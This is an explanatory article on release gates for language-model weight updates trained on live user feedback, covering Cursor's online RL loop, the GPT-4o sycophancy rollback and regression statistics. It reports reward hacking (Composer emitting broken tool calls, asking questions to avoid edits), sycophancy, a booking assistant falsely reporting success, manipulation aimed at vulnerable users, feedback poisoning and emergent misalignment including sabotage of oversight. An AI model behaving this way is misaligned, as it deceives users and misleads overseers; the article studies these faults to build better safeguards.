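# Gating, testing and rolling back weight updates learned during deployment

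## What is a weight update learned during deployment, and how is one released?

A weight update learned during deployment is a change to a language model's weights that a developer computes from how people use the model, for instance from the suggestions they accept or the complaints they type when an answer is wrong. The weights are the very large set of numbers the model uses to turn text into more text. Training sets them with an algorithm that repeatedly scores the model's outputs and shifts each weight slightly in whichever direction would have raised the score. Most developers finish training before they release a model and then leave the weights fixed, but a few keep updating them while people use the product.

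A weight update learned during deployment affects nobody until the developer swaps it in. Until then, the developer holds two checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model's weights. The incumbent is the checkpoint now serving users, and the candidate is the updated checkpoint, which nobody has yet approved. The release gate is the set of tests and decisions that the candidate must pass to replace the incumbent. Developers have long used such gates, but a gate that once had weeks may now have only part of a five-hour cycle, and it is far from obvious that tests short enough to fit can still catch a worse or less safe model.

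### From a frozen model to a loop

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual life of a model as a linear sequence: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Because the model is frozen before evaluation, testers examine the same model that is released, and their findings hold until the next version. Developers still collect feedback from users and train a new version on it, which they test and release some months later, but the model does not learn while people are talking to it.

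In a continual loop, the output of the last step feeds into the first. The Initiative illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. After six months, its weights differ from those the evaluators tested, so their report no longer describes the deployed model. The Initiative also doubts that such a system has versions, since nothing marks the point at which a million small changes become a new model.

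That last worry applies to some designs much more than others. *Infinite-Parameter LLMs* (Hernández-Lobato, 2026) proposes a small network that generates adjustments to the weights of a larger shared network from whatever the user supplies, and keeps revising them during the session. The developer would have no candidate update to hold back, and could only approve the generator and hope that the approval covers all the weights it might produce. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026), from researchers at Microsoft, describes a method that works in rounds. The deployed model collects records of its interactions on the user's side, a server extracts lessons from them and trains them into the weights, and the developer deploys the result to collect the next batch. Each round ends in a checkpoint that someone can test. The commercial loop that Cursor has described also works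 in rounds, repeating the older sequence of train, freeze, evaluate and deploy several times a day.

### Why weights differ from memory files and prompts

Many products appear to learn from their users without any change to their weights. An assistant may write notes to a memory file, look up documents, or follow a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation. In each case the new knowledge enters as text. The model reads it again on each request and, as Hernández-Lobato points out, discards it when the request ends. *Learning on the Job* (2026) studies agents that learn from deployment feedback this way, with frozen weights.

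Text has two practical advantages over weight updates for anyone running a gate. First, a reviewer can read it and compare today's memory file with yesterday's line by line. A weight update may change billions of numbers by tiny amounts, and no single number corresponds to a lesson such as "ask before deleting a file". Second, a developer can delete a retrieved document that causes harm, whereas the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights without affecting the rest. The habit of refusing dangerous requests is stored in the same weights as everything else, so an update meant to improve coding can weaken it.

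*One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) studies automatic edits to a harness, which is the prompts, tools and control code around a model. Each round of edits comes with a prediction of which tasks it will fix, and the next round checks the prediction. The selection score penalises a round for every task that the current version solved and the new version fails. If no version matches or beats the starting harness on the tasks used for selection, the procedure returns the starting harness. The paper attributes this guarantee to the ability to revert files one at a time, and holds that weight updates cannot have it.

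This seems only partly right. A developer cannot revert one lesson inside a set of weights, but can keep the earlier checkpoint and serve it again if nothing better turns up, which guarantees the same minimum performance. The developer does lose the ability to undo only part of an update. If a candidate improves nine things and damages a tenth, the developer can either train again or choose between releasing the candidate as it is and keeping the current model.

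### Cursor's first loop: Tab

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI models. Its Tab model predicts the programmer's next change and suggests it, and the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. In September 2025 the company released a version trained on those key presses. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) explains the method, a form of reinforcement learning, which trains a model to increase the average of a numerical reward.

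Their simplified example assigns 0.75 to an accepted suggestion, −0.25 to a rejected one and 0 to showing nothing. If the user will accept with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ exceeds 25%. A model that maximises this reward therefore stays silent whenever acceptance is less likely than that. The real reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

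To raise the reward, the training algorithm needs to know which way to move the weights. It relies on the policy gradient theorem, which in its simplest form reads

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,\;a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $J$ for the average reward, $s$ for the state of the user's code, $a$ for the suggestion, $R$ for the reward and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability that the model makes that suggestion in that state. The update makes each suggestion more likely in proportion to the reward it earned, averaged over many cases. The most important condition for release is the one under the expectation sign, which requires the suggestions to come from the model being trained, with its current weights $\theta$. Such data are called on-policy data. Once the weights change, earlier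 suggestions come from a different model, and the only way to get new on-policy data from real users is to deploy the new checkpoint to them.

The training loop cannot improve a model for long unless the updated model is released. When Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a checkpoint and gather the data for the next step. According to Cursor, most other providers trained on static datasets or used paid labelling, and released a new model every few months.

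The resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both percentages are relative and the number of requests stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all of the gain came from suggestions that users no longer had to dismiss. The reward encouraged this, and it was probably a relief to users, but the improvement is narrower than the 28% figure suggests.

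### The five-hour loop: Composer

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (March 2026), describes how Cursor extended the Tab approach to Composer. Composer is an agent, a model that carries out whole programming tasks by reading files, editing code and running commands. Developers usually train such agents in simulated coding environments, where the computer is easy to simulate but the person supervising the agent is not. Training on live use removes the need to simulate that person.

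Each cycle begins with software in the editor recording how users respond to the current checkpoint. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from these interactions. Data pipelines turn the users' responses into reward signals, which are numbers that measure how good each model output was. The training system uses these signals to calculate and apply an adjustment to all the model's weights, which produces a candidate checkpoint. Cursor then runs the candidate on its evaluation suites, including CursorBench, its own benchmark of software engineering tasks, to look for significant regressions, meaning losses of quality compared with the earlier version. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the candidate, and the next cycle begins with users' responses to it.

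The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can ship several checkpoints in a day. As the Tab equation implies, speed matters because it keeps the data on-policy, or nearly so. Even then, the signal is noisy and training needs large batches to make progress. Older data would make training harder still and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. The timing also depends on how quickly users react, which for Composer is typically within an hour of an edit. Cursor expects agents to take on longer tasks, with users judging a finished piece of work every few hours and the loop receiving fewer but clearer signals.

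Cursor reports one set of live results, from an A/B test, which randomly splits users or requests between two versions and compares the outcomes. The test ran in Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model for the user. For Composer 1.5, edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response latency fell by 10.3%.

All three measures improved, and live behaviour is better evidence than a benchmark score. But the post does not report the sample size, duration, margin of error or number of checkpoints between the two versions. If there were many checkpoints, the typical change between consecutive ones was far smaller than 2% and much harder to distinguish from noise. The first two measures are also probably closely related to the reward signal. They show that training improved what it was optimising, which is weaker evidence that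 the code was more secure or easier to maintain, particularly as Composer's training has at times raised the reward without improving the work.

### Who else does this

This loop may no longer run as Cursor described it. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company on 14 August 2026 and renamed the editor Grok Build in early December, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026). By November, the model menu on Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed Grok but no longer listed Composer.

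There is less evidence about other developers. The venture capital firm Greylock, in *RL in Real Life*, names Cognition, another maker of coding agents, alongside Cursor as an early adopter of online reinforcement learning from accepted suggestions, but this is an investor's remark and Greylock doesn't describe the system. GitHub trains its own model for next-edit suggestions in its Copilot assistant, but the improvements it lists for a recent release are a shorter prompt, better filtering of training data, synthetic data from larger models and retuned training settings, none of which is a live loop. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* provides a version of Cursor's method that outsiders can run, and *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* describes research on training chat models from users' follow-up messages. In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance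 Initiative judged that continual learning at scale had not reached the most capable general models. Cursor's loop is a partial exception, limited to one product and one kind of work.

### The stages of a release gate

A full release gate has seven stages, roughly in order of how many users each exposes to the candidate:

1. In offline evaluation, the developer runs the candidate on stored tasks and prompts and compares its results with the incumbent's.
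2. In expert review, people who know the field read a sample of the candidate's outputs and look for faults that no score picks up.
3. In a shadow test, the candidate answers copies of live requests while users see only the incumbent's answers.
4. In a canary, a small share of live traffic goes to the candidate and the rest stays with the incumbent.
5. In a staged rollout, the developer widens that share in steps and decides at each step whether to continue, stop or reverse.
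6. In monitoring, the developer tracks quality, errors and complaints for as long as the checkpoint serves users.
7. In a rollback, the developer returns traffic to an earlier checkpoint because something has gone wrong.

Few developers will run all seven on every update. Cursor's published cycle goes straight from offline evaluation to deployment, followed by monitoring, and its post does not present the A/B test as a requirement for every checkpoint. RLinf's version runs an A/B test before deployment and ships the new model only if its acceptance rate is higher than the old one's.

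The release process can be simple. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), an experiment with a small model of four billion weights, describes a small but complete gate. A candidate may lose no more than 0.05 in accuracy on the held-out tests of any earlier release. The serving software must also confirm that it has loaded the right weights and reproduce at least 75% of the answers on up to eight test tasks, which guards against testing one model and shipping another. Release then consists of moving a pointer, the name the software uses to look up the current model. The pointer moves only if it still points to the release that the candidate was tested against, which prevents the candidate from overwriting an update released in the meantime. A rollback moves the pointer to the release from which the current one was trained.

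*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, separates validation, which checks whether the evidence for an update extends beyond the cases that produced it, from authorisation, which determines who may approve the update, and scoping, which determines which users receive it. Scoping will matter more if Cursor carries out its plan to tailor Composer to particular organisations, because each tailored version would be a separate candidate. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (2026) adds that each update should leave evidence that others can review, with a log of what changed and a working way to reverse it.

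### The two errors

A gate can let through a bad update or block a good one. According to the survey of coding agents, a permissive gate lets an agent adapt quickly but accumulate faults, while a conservative gate keeps the agent stable but discards useful learning.

A small calculation shows how the costs set the standard. Suppose that, after all the tests, the developer puts the probability that the candidate is worse than the incumbent at $q$. Shipping a worse candidate costs $L$, and shipping a better one gains $G$. Shipping pays on average when $(1-q)G > qL$, that is, when

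$$q < \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

If a bad update does nine times as much harm as a good one does good, the developer should ship an update only when the chance of harm is below 10%. The same calculation determines when Tab withholds a suggestion.

The loss $L$ grows with the time the bad checkpoint serves users, so quick detection reduces it. Part of the loss may be permanent. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that a rollback restores a configuration but cannot reverse what an agent has already done in the outside world. A coding agent, for example, can delete files. A live loop adds to the loss, because the bad checkpoint also produces the data for its successor.

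Blocking a good update wastes the computation used to produce it and leaves users with the older model. In a fast loop, one such mistake loses only about one cycle's progress, because the incumbent keeps serving users and collecting data, and another candidate arrives about five hours later. The developer does have to restart training from the incumbent, since data from the incumbent are off-policy for the blocked candidate. *The Frontier Must Grow* enforces this by accepting only candidates trained from the current release. The small loss from a single wrongful block is a reason for a strict gate when a bad update could do lasting harm. But repeated mistakes add up, and if the gate blocks half of all good updates, the product improves at about half the speed. A gate for frequent updates has many chances to be wrong, because most candidates differ so little from the incumbent that a small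 gain is hard to tell from a small loss.

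## What has gone wrong with models trained on live feedback?

The best-documented failure is a version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released in April 2025 and had to roll back within days, even though it had gone through most of a release gate. OpenAI had trained it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains which tests the company ran and how it weighed the results.

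OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, or one every two to three months, which is slower than Cursor's fast loop. A lack of time therefore probably wasn't the main reason for what went wrong.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI builds such an update by testing many small training changes separately and then combining them in one candidate. The April candidate combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT keeps from earlier conversations) and fresher data. One change added a reward signal computed from the ratings. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

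Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In a hypothetical example, the primary signal lowers the reward for a flattering answer by 0.30, and each of three changes raises it by 0.12. Any one change still leaves a net reduction of 0.18, so training discourages flattery. Testing the changes one at a time would therefore miss the problem, because training encourages flattery only when all three are combined and the reward rises by 0.06.

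OpenAI's offline evaluations of the combined candidate generally looked good, including those of behaviour, but none tracked sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but nobody had yet turned that work into a release test. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, whereas a sycophantic model harms well-meaning ones. Users in a small A/B test seemed to like the candidate.

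The only warning came from expert review, in which experienced OpenAI staff spend time talking with each candidate model. Some of them reported that this one felt "slightly off". They did not name sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these vague concerns against good metrics and chose to launch.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI monitored early usage over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem without changing the weights. On Monday 28 April it began returning traffic to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. While the update was live, the model fuelled users' anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The product had 500 million weekly users, according to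 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the rollback.

Willison (2025), in a blog post that shares its title with OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the human testers. This seems right about the decision, but a more basic flaw was that the A/B test counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, when training had just rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings. A candidate that became sycophantic because sycophancy earns thumbs-up ratings would do well in the test for the same reason. If sound and sycophantic updates would both pass 90% of the time, a developer can't learn from a pass whether an update is sycophantic.

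Two stages failed before OpenAI made the wrong decision. The offline evaluation had no test for the fault, and the A/B test measured something that the fault improves. Expert reviewers did notice a problem, but described it too vaguely to change the decision. The update also reached everyone in about a day, while OpenAI needed about three days to recognise the problem. Holding it at a small share of traffic over the weekend would probably have limited the harm, although fewer users would also have produced fewer complaints.

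OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good and the evidence is only qualitative. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, offer volunteers an optional "alpha" phase, and publish notes on the limitations of even small updates. OpenAI had said in its first statement that future training would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The commitment to let human testers block a launch addresses the failure most directly, but it is also the hardest to apply to a five-hour cycle, because people need time with a model before they can tell that something is wrong.

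### Composer's two reward hacks

Reward hacking means raising the reward signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in Composer where the reward function left the model a way to avoid being penalized.

One case involved tool calls, the structured requests through which Composer reads files and runs commands. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the tool call was invalid. This probably looked like harmless data cleaning, but an example that Cursor throws away can't lower the reward. Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure costs 1. A task with success probability $p$ then has an expected reward of

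$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1,$$

which is negative whenever $p$ is below 50%. A broken tool call earns 0, so on any task that the model will probably fail, breaking the call is the better choice. Training can find this without ever rewarding a broken call. Each failure makes the ordinary attempt less likely, and some of the lost probability goes to broken calls, which nothing pushes down.

Cursor's Composer model started emitting broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those calls weren't penalized. Cursor fixed the problem by counting them as negative examples. The same incentive to avoid penalties keeps Cursor's Tab model silent when a suggestion is unlikely to be accepted, but that silence is useful.

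The other case involved clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward depends on the edits it makes, and a reply that only asks a question contains no code to penalize. Composer began to ask questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function favored more questions without limit. The share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply, but Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

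The post doesn't report how many checkpoints carried either fault or how long users were exposed. Both faults probably grew over many checkpoints. If so, each candidate would have looked much like the one before it and could easily have passed a comparison with the incumbent.

### Do users expose reward hacks?

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users want their work done and will object. If the reward captures what users want, raising it leads to a better model by definition, and each attempted hack reveals a flaw to fix.

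This argument depends almost entirely on the reward capturing what users want, and a reward hack is a case in which it does not. A hack produces a bug report only if users notice the fault, dislike it, and react in a way that the developer records. Cursor's examples are weak evidence that this happens. The company found the clarifying questions by tracking the edit rate, and the broken tool calls had escaped the reward because the data pipeline was discarding them.

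Meta has come close to a direct test of training on user feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can attach to a reply from Meta's chatbot. Only about 0.1% of replies receive one. The researchers trained a small model to predict the probability of a heart, then used that prediction as a reward in training a 70-billion-weight Llama model, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They trained three versions that differed only in the weight given to the heart reward, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta then randomly assigned users to the versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

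| Weight on hearts | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and the model had learned to end conversations. The version that gave hearts the most weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had not finished. The researchers reported visible reward hacking only in that version, but both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

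This counts against Cursor's argument. The version with the worst reward hacking won the live test, so a gate that picked the version with more hearts would have shipped it. In the training data, replies with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. If that ratio held in the live test, the extra goodbyes account for only about 2 of the 28 percentage points. Most of the gain probably came from a warmer, more excitable tone, which is much harder to classify as either an improvement or a hack.

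Han and colleagues also propose gating releases on the predicted heart rate, together with checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety. Across ten earlier models, none trained to raise the prediction, it had a correlation of 0.95 with the live change in hearts. For versions trained to raise it, the prediction still matched the direction of the live change, but more hearts now went with a lower helpfulness score, so an accurate forecast of hearts was not enough to show that a model had improved.

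Ordinary use provides similar evidence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of the assistant Claude had rated. An AI classifier identified conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming a delusion or scripting a personal message that the user then sent. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for such distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

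The study's most useful test of Cursor's argument comes from cases in which the distortion seemed to have actually happened. Ratings were still above average where users had apparently adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they had acted on advice or adopted judgements that were not their own, often with signs of regret. People marked the model down when they recognised the harm. The study can't show how the same users would have rated a better answer, and each rating covers a whole conversation, but the pattern closely fits the limits of the argument.

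Programmers are better placed to judge a model's output than people asking for life advice, because faulty code often fails in front of them. But a security hole can go unnoticed for months, long after Cursor has collected its feedback on the edit, and that feedback will often be positive.

A developer can look for such hacks before release. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, describe how Slingshot AI does this for Ash, its mental-health chatbot. They replayed 1,500 openings of real conversations, had a simulated user continue each one, and used a separate model to predict whether the user would come back. Choosing replies only for how likely the user was to agree produced 95% of the improvement in predicted retention that the company's full mix of 26 signals did, so this measure alone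 barely distinguishes the two approaches.

Users wrote shorter messages when replies were chosen for agreement and similar signals, so signs of distress fell because people were disclosing less. One training method scored well on predicted retention even though the chatbot's replies had collapsed into a repeated filler word, which the researchers confirmed by reading the dialogues. In comparisons where simulation and live use both showed a significant change, they agreed on its direction only 86% of the time, so Zhu and colleagues treat simulation as a screen before a live A/B test. Their final model improved retention in the live test.

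### Harm aimed at a few users

An average can also hide a fault that affects only some people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training Llama 3 8B, a small model, on ratings from simulated users. In each round, they collected conversations with the current model and trained it on the ones that users had liked or disliked most. They then repeated the process with the updated model.

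Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds when all the simulated users gave exploitable ratings. One booking assistant learned to report that a failed booking had succeeded, because users could not see the error message. The researchers then made a therapy-like setting more realistic by letting only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from details in their background and encouraged their destructive habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

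Standard public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity missed this, and the model trained with 2% exploitable users scored the same as the original. Mixing safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting but improved the benchmark scores, which is arguably worse than doing nothing. Using another AI model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the lies, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead.

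Live averages would not help much either. If 2% of users complained twice as often as before and nobody else changed, total complaints would rise by only 2%. Here the rise would be even smaller, because the affected users are the ones giving higher ratings.

These users were simulated, and the researchers chose settings in which they expected trouble. But the effect persisted when the model was not told that the exploitable users were gullible, and it also appeared in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion weights. Later work with real users partly supports the finding. In a sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations, *Who's in Charge?* found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300, and conversations with more vulnerable users had more potential for distortion. This is a correlation, so it doesn't establish that training on ratings taught the model to single out vulnerable users.

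### Poisoned feedback

Some users may give misleading feedback on purpose. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (*LLM Hypnosis*, 2025) showed that one person with an ordinary account, using only prompts and votes, could do lasting damage to a shared model that learns from ratings, making it assert false facts or favour insecure coding patterns for all users. A few hundred interactions were enough in their experiments on models of about 7 billion weights.

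Scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. To find an upper limit on the effect, the researchers put bad examples directly into the training data, where they made up 10% of 2,000 examples. The model then chose the planted falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice trials, but its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%, too small a drop for any reasonable gate to block a candidate.

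A commercial loop that aggregates billions of tokens would dilute one attacker's input far more than this experiment did. It is unclear how much protection that gives, because Hillel and colleagues cite other research in which the number of malicious examples mattered more than their share of the data. Limiting how much any one account can contribute seems worthwhile either way, since testing can only catch a planted fact if a test question happens to cover it.

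### Losing safety training

Even harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) gave the small model LLaMA2-7B safety training on 10,000 examples, then fine-tuned it (trained it further on specialised data) using three harmless datasets: maths word problems, film review sentiment and Python programming. They then gave the model harmful requests from three test sets and measured the attack success rate, the share of requests that got an unsafe answer.

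| Fine-tuning data | Attack success, harmless data | Attack success, 10% harmful data | Attack success, harmless data with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 66.0% | 76.7% | 0.5% |
| Film reviews | 6.2% | 78.3% | 0.7% |
| Code | 46.4% | 86.9% | 0.5% |

Inspecting the training data would not reveal that maths problems do ten times as much damage as film reviews, so the updated model still needs to be tested. The researchers attribute the damage to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task overwrites what a network learned for an old one.

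The last column comes from a method called dark experience replay. The developer keeps a small set of safety prompts $x$ and, for each, the raw output scores $z$ that the model gave before fine-tuning. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)}\left[\lVert f_\theta(x) - z \rVert^2\right],$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the error on the new task, $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's current output scores and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training holds them to the old ones. Safety examples equal to 5% of the task data were enough. The cost was modest on maths, where accuracy fell from 24.8% with ordinary fine-tuning to 22.0%. Over-caution was a bigger problem. When a tenth of the maths data was harmful, the model trained with replay refused 14.4% of safe prompts that merely looked dangerous, against 1.3% with ordinary fine-tuning.

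These models are small and old, and three training passes over someone else's text probably change a model more than one five-hour update on its own outputs. But a live loop makes many updates, and small losses can accumulate. This is one of the easier faults to catch, because a developer can test every candidate on a fixed set of harmful requests before anyone uses it, as long as the developer also checks that the candidate still answers safe requests.

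### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

Refusal tests do not cover everything that training can damage. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security hole. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave malicious answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, for example by recommending violence or praising Nazi ideology. The original model gave no malicious answers to these questions. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate after fine-tuning was about 50%.

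The researchers call this emergent misalignment. It did not appear in models trained on secure code, or in models trained on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. The researchers suggest that the apparent intent behind the examples matters more than the code itself. The affected models typically still refused explicitly harmful requests, so they would have passed a release gate that tested only refusals. They also misbehaved more often when a question resembled the training data in format, so a gate that tests a coding agent only through ordinary chat could understate the problem.

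Live feedback trains a model through rewards, which can make it broadly misaligned even without bad examples to copy. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini with graders that rewarded incorrect answers in a single field, such as car maintenance or law. Several of the models became broadly misaligned. The effect was weaker in models that had received safety training, which is mildly reassuring for commercial products.

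No developer would choose such a grader, so the same researchers' experiment with reward hacking on real coding tasks is the closer comparison. A model that had learned to cheat scored 0% on their main misalignment test, but more specific tests showed that it had become more deceptive, hallucinated more and was more willing to sabotage oversight. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how this might develop through repeated training, which can turn one shortcut into a general habit of pursuing whatever the evaluator rewards. Shortcuts like Composer's could start this process, although Cursor has not reported any wider effect.

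There is some doubt about how robust emergent misalignment is. Wang and colleagues found that 35 steps of training on secure code almost eliminated it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found a similarly fast recovery, then traced much of it to differences in the length of the training responses. With length held constant, models could go back and forth between aligned and misaligned behaviour. The paper concludes that emergent misalignment is brittle and depends on superficial features of the data. I don't think this should reassure developers who train on live feedback much, because their data change with every update and a fault that comes and goes easily is a reason to test each checkpoint.

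Those tests would need more than a single misalignment score. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates often misbehaved in very different ways, so a candidate could match the current model's overall rate while becoming much worse on one behaviour.

### How each fault would show

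How soon a developer finds a fault depends mostly on whether it measures the right thing. The times below are rough estimates, except for the three days for GPT-4o, which is based on OpenAI's dates.

| Fault | Signal that would reveal it | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, as in GPT-4o | A dedicated test or expert conversations; otherwise complaints | Before release with a test; about three days into the rollout without one |
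| Broken tool calls that escape a penalty | The share of invalid calls, including those left out of training | Hours after release, once the share is large enough to stand out |
| Questions in place of risky edits | The share of responses with an edit, tracked over many checkpoints | Days, if each update adds only a little |
| Pleasing but less helpful replies | Helpfulness scores that do not depend on user ratings | Before release; possibly never from ratings alone |
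| Hidden flaws in code that users accept | Security tests and later bug reports | Before release for known flaws; months for others |
| Harm aimed at a few users | Separate results for vulnerable users, and a close reading of training conversations | Weeks; possibly never from averages |
| Poisoned facts or coding habits | A question about the particular fact or habit | Before release only if a tester happens to ask |
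| Loss of refusals | Attack success rate on a fixed set of harmful requests | Before release |
| Broad misbehaviour from narrow training | Separate tests for deception and other behaviours, in the product's usual format | Before release, for the behaviours tested |

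## How does an offline regression check decide whether an update passes?

An offline regression check passes or rejects an update based on the difference between the candidate's and the incumbent's scores. Suppose the incumbent solves 800 of 1,000 tasks and the candidate solves 795. Another 1,000 tasks of the same kind might easily have put the candidate ahead, so these scores alone don't show whether the candidate is worse. Before running the test, the developer has to choose what the data must rule out.

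### Superiority and non-inferiority

Let $\Delta$ be the candidate's true average score minus the incumbent's, over all tasks of the relevant kind. In a superiority test, the candidate passes only if the data rule out $\Delta \le 0$, so that it is very probably better. In a non-inferiority test, it passes if the data rule out a loss as large as a margin $\varepsilon$, which the developer fixes beforehand. Both tests use a lower confidence bound,

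$$L = \bar{d} - 1.645\,\mathrm{SE},$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the observed difference and SE is its standard error, the typical size of the sampling error. The factor 1.645 keeps $L$ below the true $\Delta$ in about 95% of tests. A superiority test requires $L > 0$ and a non-inferiority test requires $L > -\varepsilon$.

If the two checkpoints in the example got different results on 95 of the 1,000 tasks, the standard error is about one percentage point and $L$ is about −2.1 points. The candidate fails the superiority test. It passes a non-inferiority test with a three-point margin but fails one with a one-point margin.

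A gate can also get the burden of proof backwards by blocking an update only when the data show harm. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives an example in which the candidate is truly 20 points worse, the margin is 5 points and the standard error is 10. The candidate passes 56% of the time under the backwards rule and less than 0.1% of the time under the non-inferiority test. The backwards rule is also easier to pass with less data, which is a problem for a gate that has to run quickly.

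The gap was even wider in their simulation of a test set with 32 slices (parts of the test set, such as one language or one type of task). The candidate slightly exceeded the permitted loss on one slice. The backwards rule released it in 99.7% of trials, while the non-inferiority test released it in 2.6%.

The margin should depend on how much harm a loss would do. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, uses a margin of two points because its 2,000 items cannot resolve a smaller difference. The margin was fixed before the data were examined, which prevents the auditor from choosing a convenient one later. But a developer who cannot accept a one-point drop in refusals of harmful requests should collect more items rather than accept a two-point margin because the test set is small.

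### Scoring both checkpoints on the same items

The standard error depends heavily on whether both checkpoints answer the same items. For scores $X$ and $Y$,

$$\operatorname{Var}(X-Y) = \operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Y) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y).$$

Two consecutive checkpoints mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the covariance is large and removes most of the variance of the difference between their scores. With separate sets of 1,000 tasks each, the standard error in the example would be 1.8 points instead of 1. The developer would need more than three times as many tasks to get the same precision.

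*Confidence Is Not a Promise* compares proportions with the exact McNemar test, which counts only the items whose result changed, because items that both checkpoints pass or both fail give no evidence about which is better. If the checkpoints are equally good, each changed item is as likely to be a gain as a loss, so the number of gains should vary like the number of heads in the same number of fair coin tosses.

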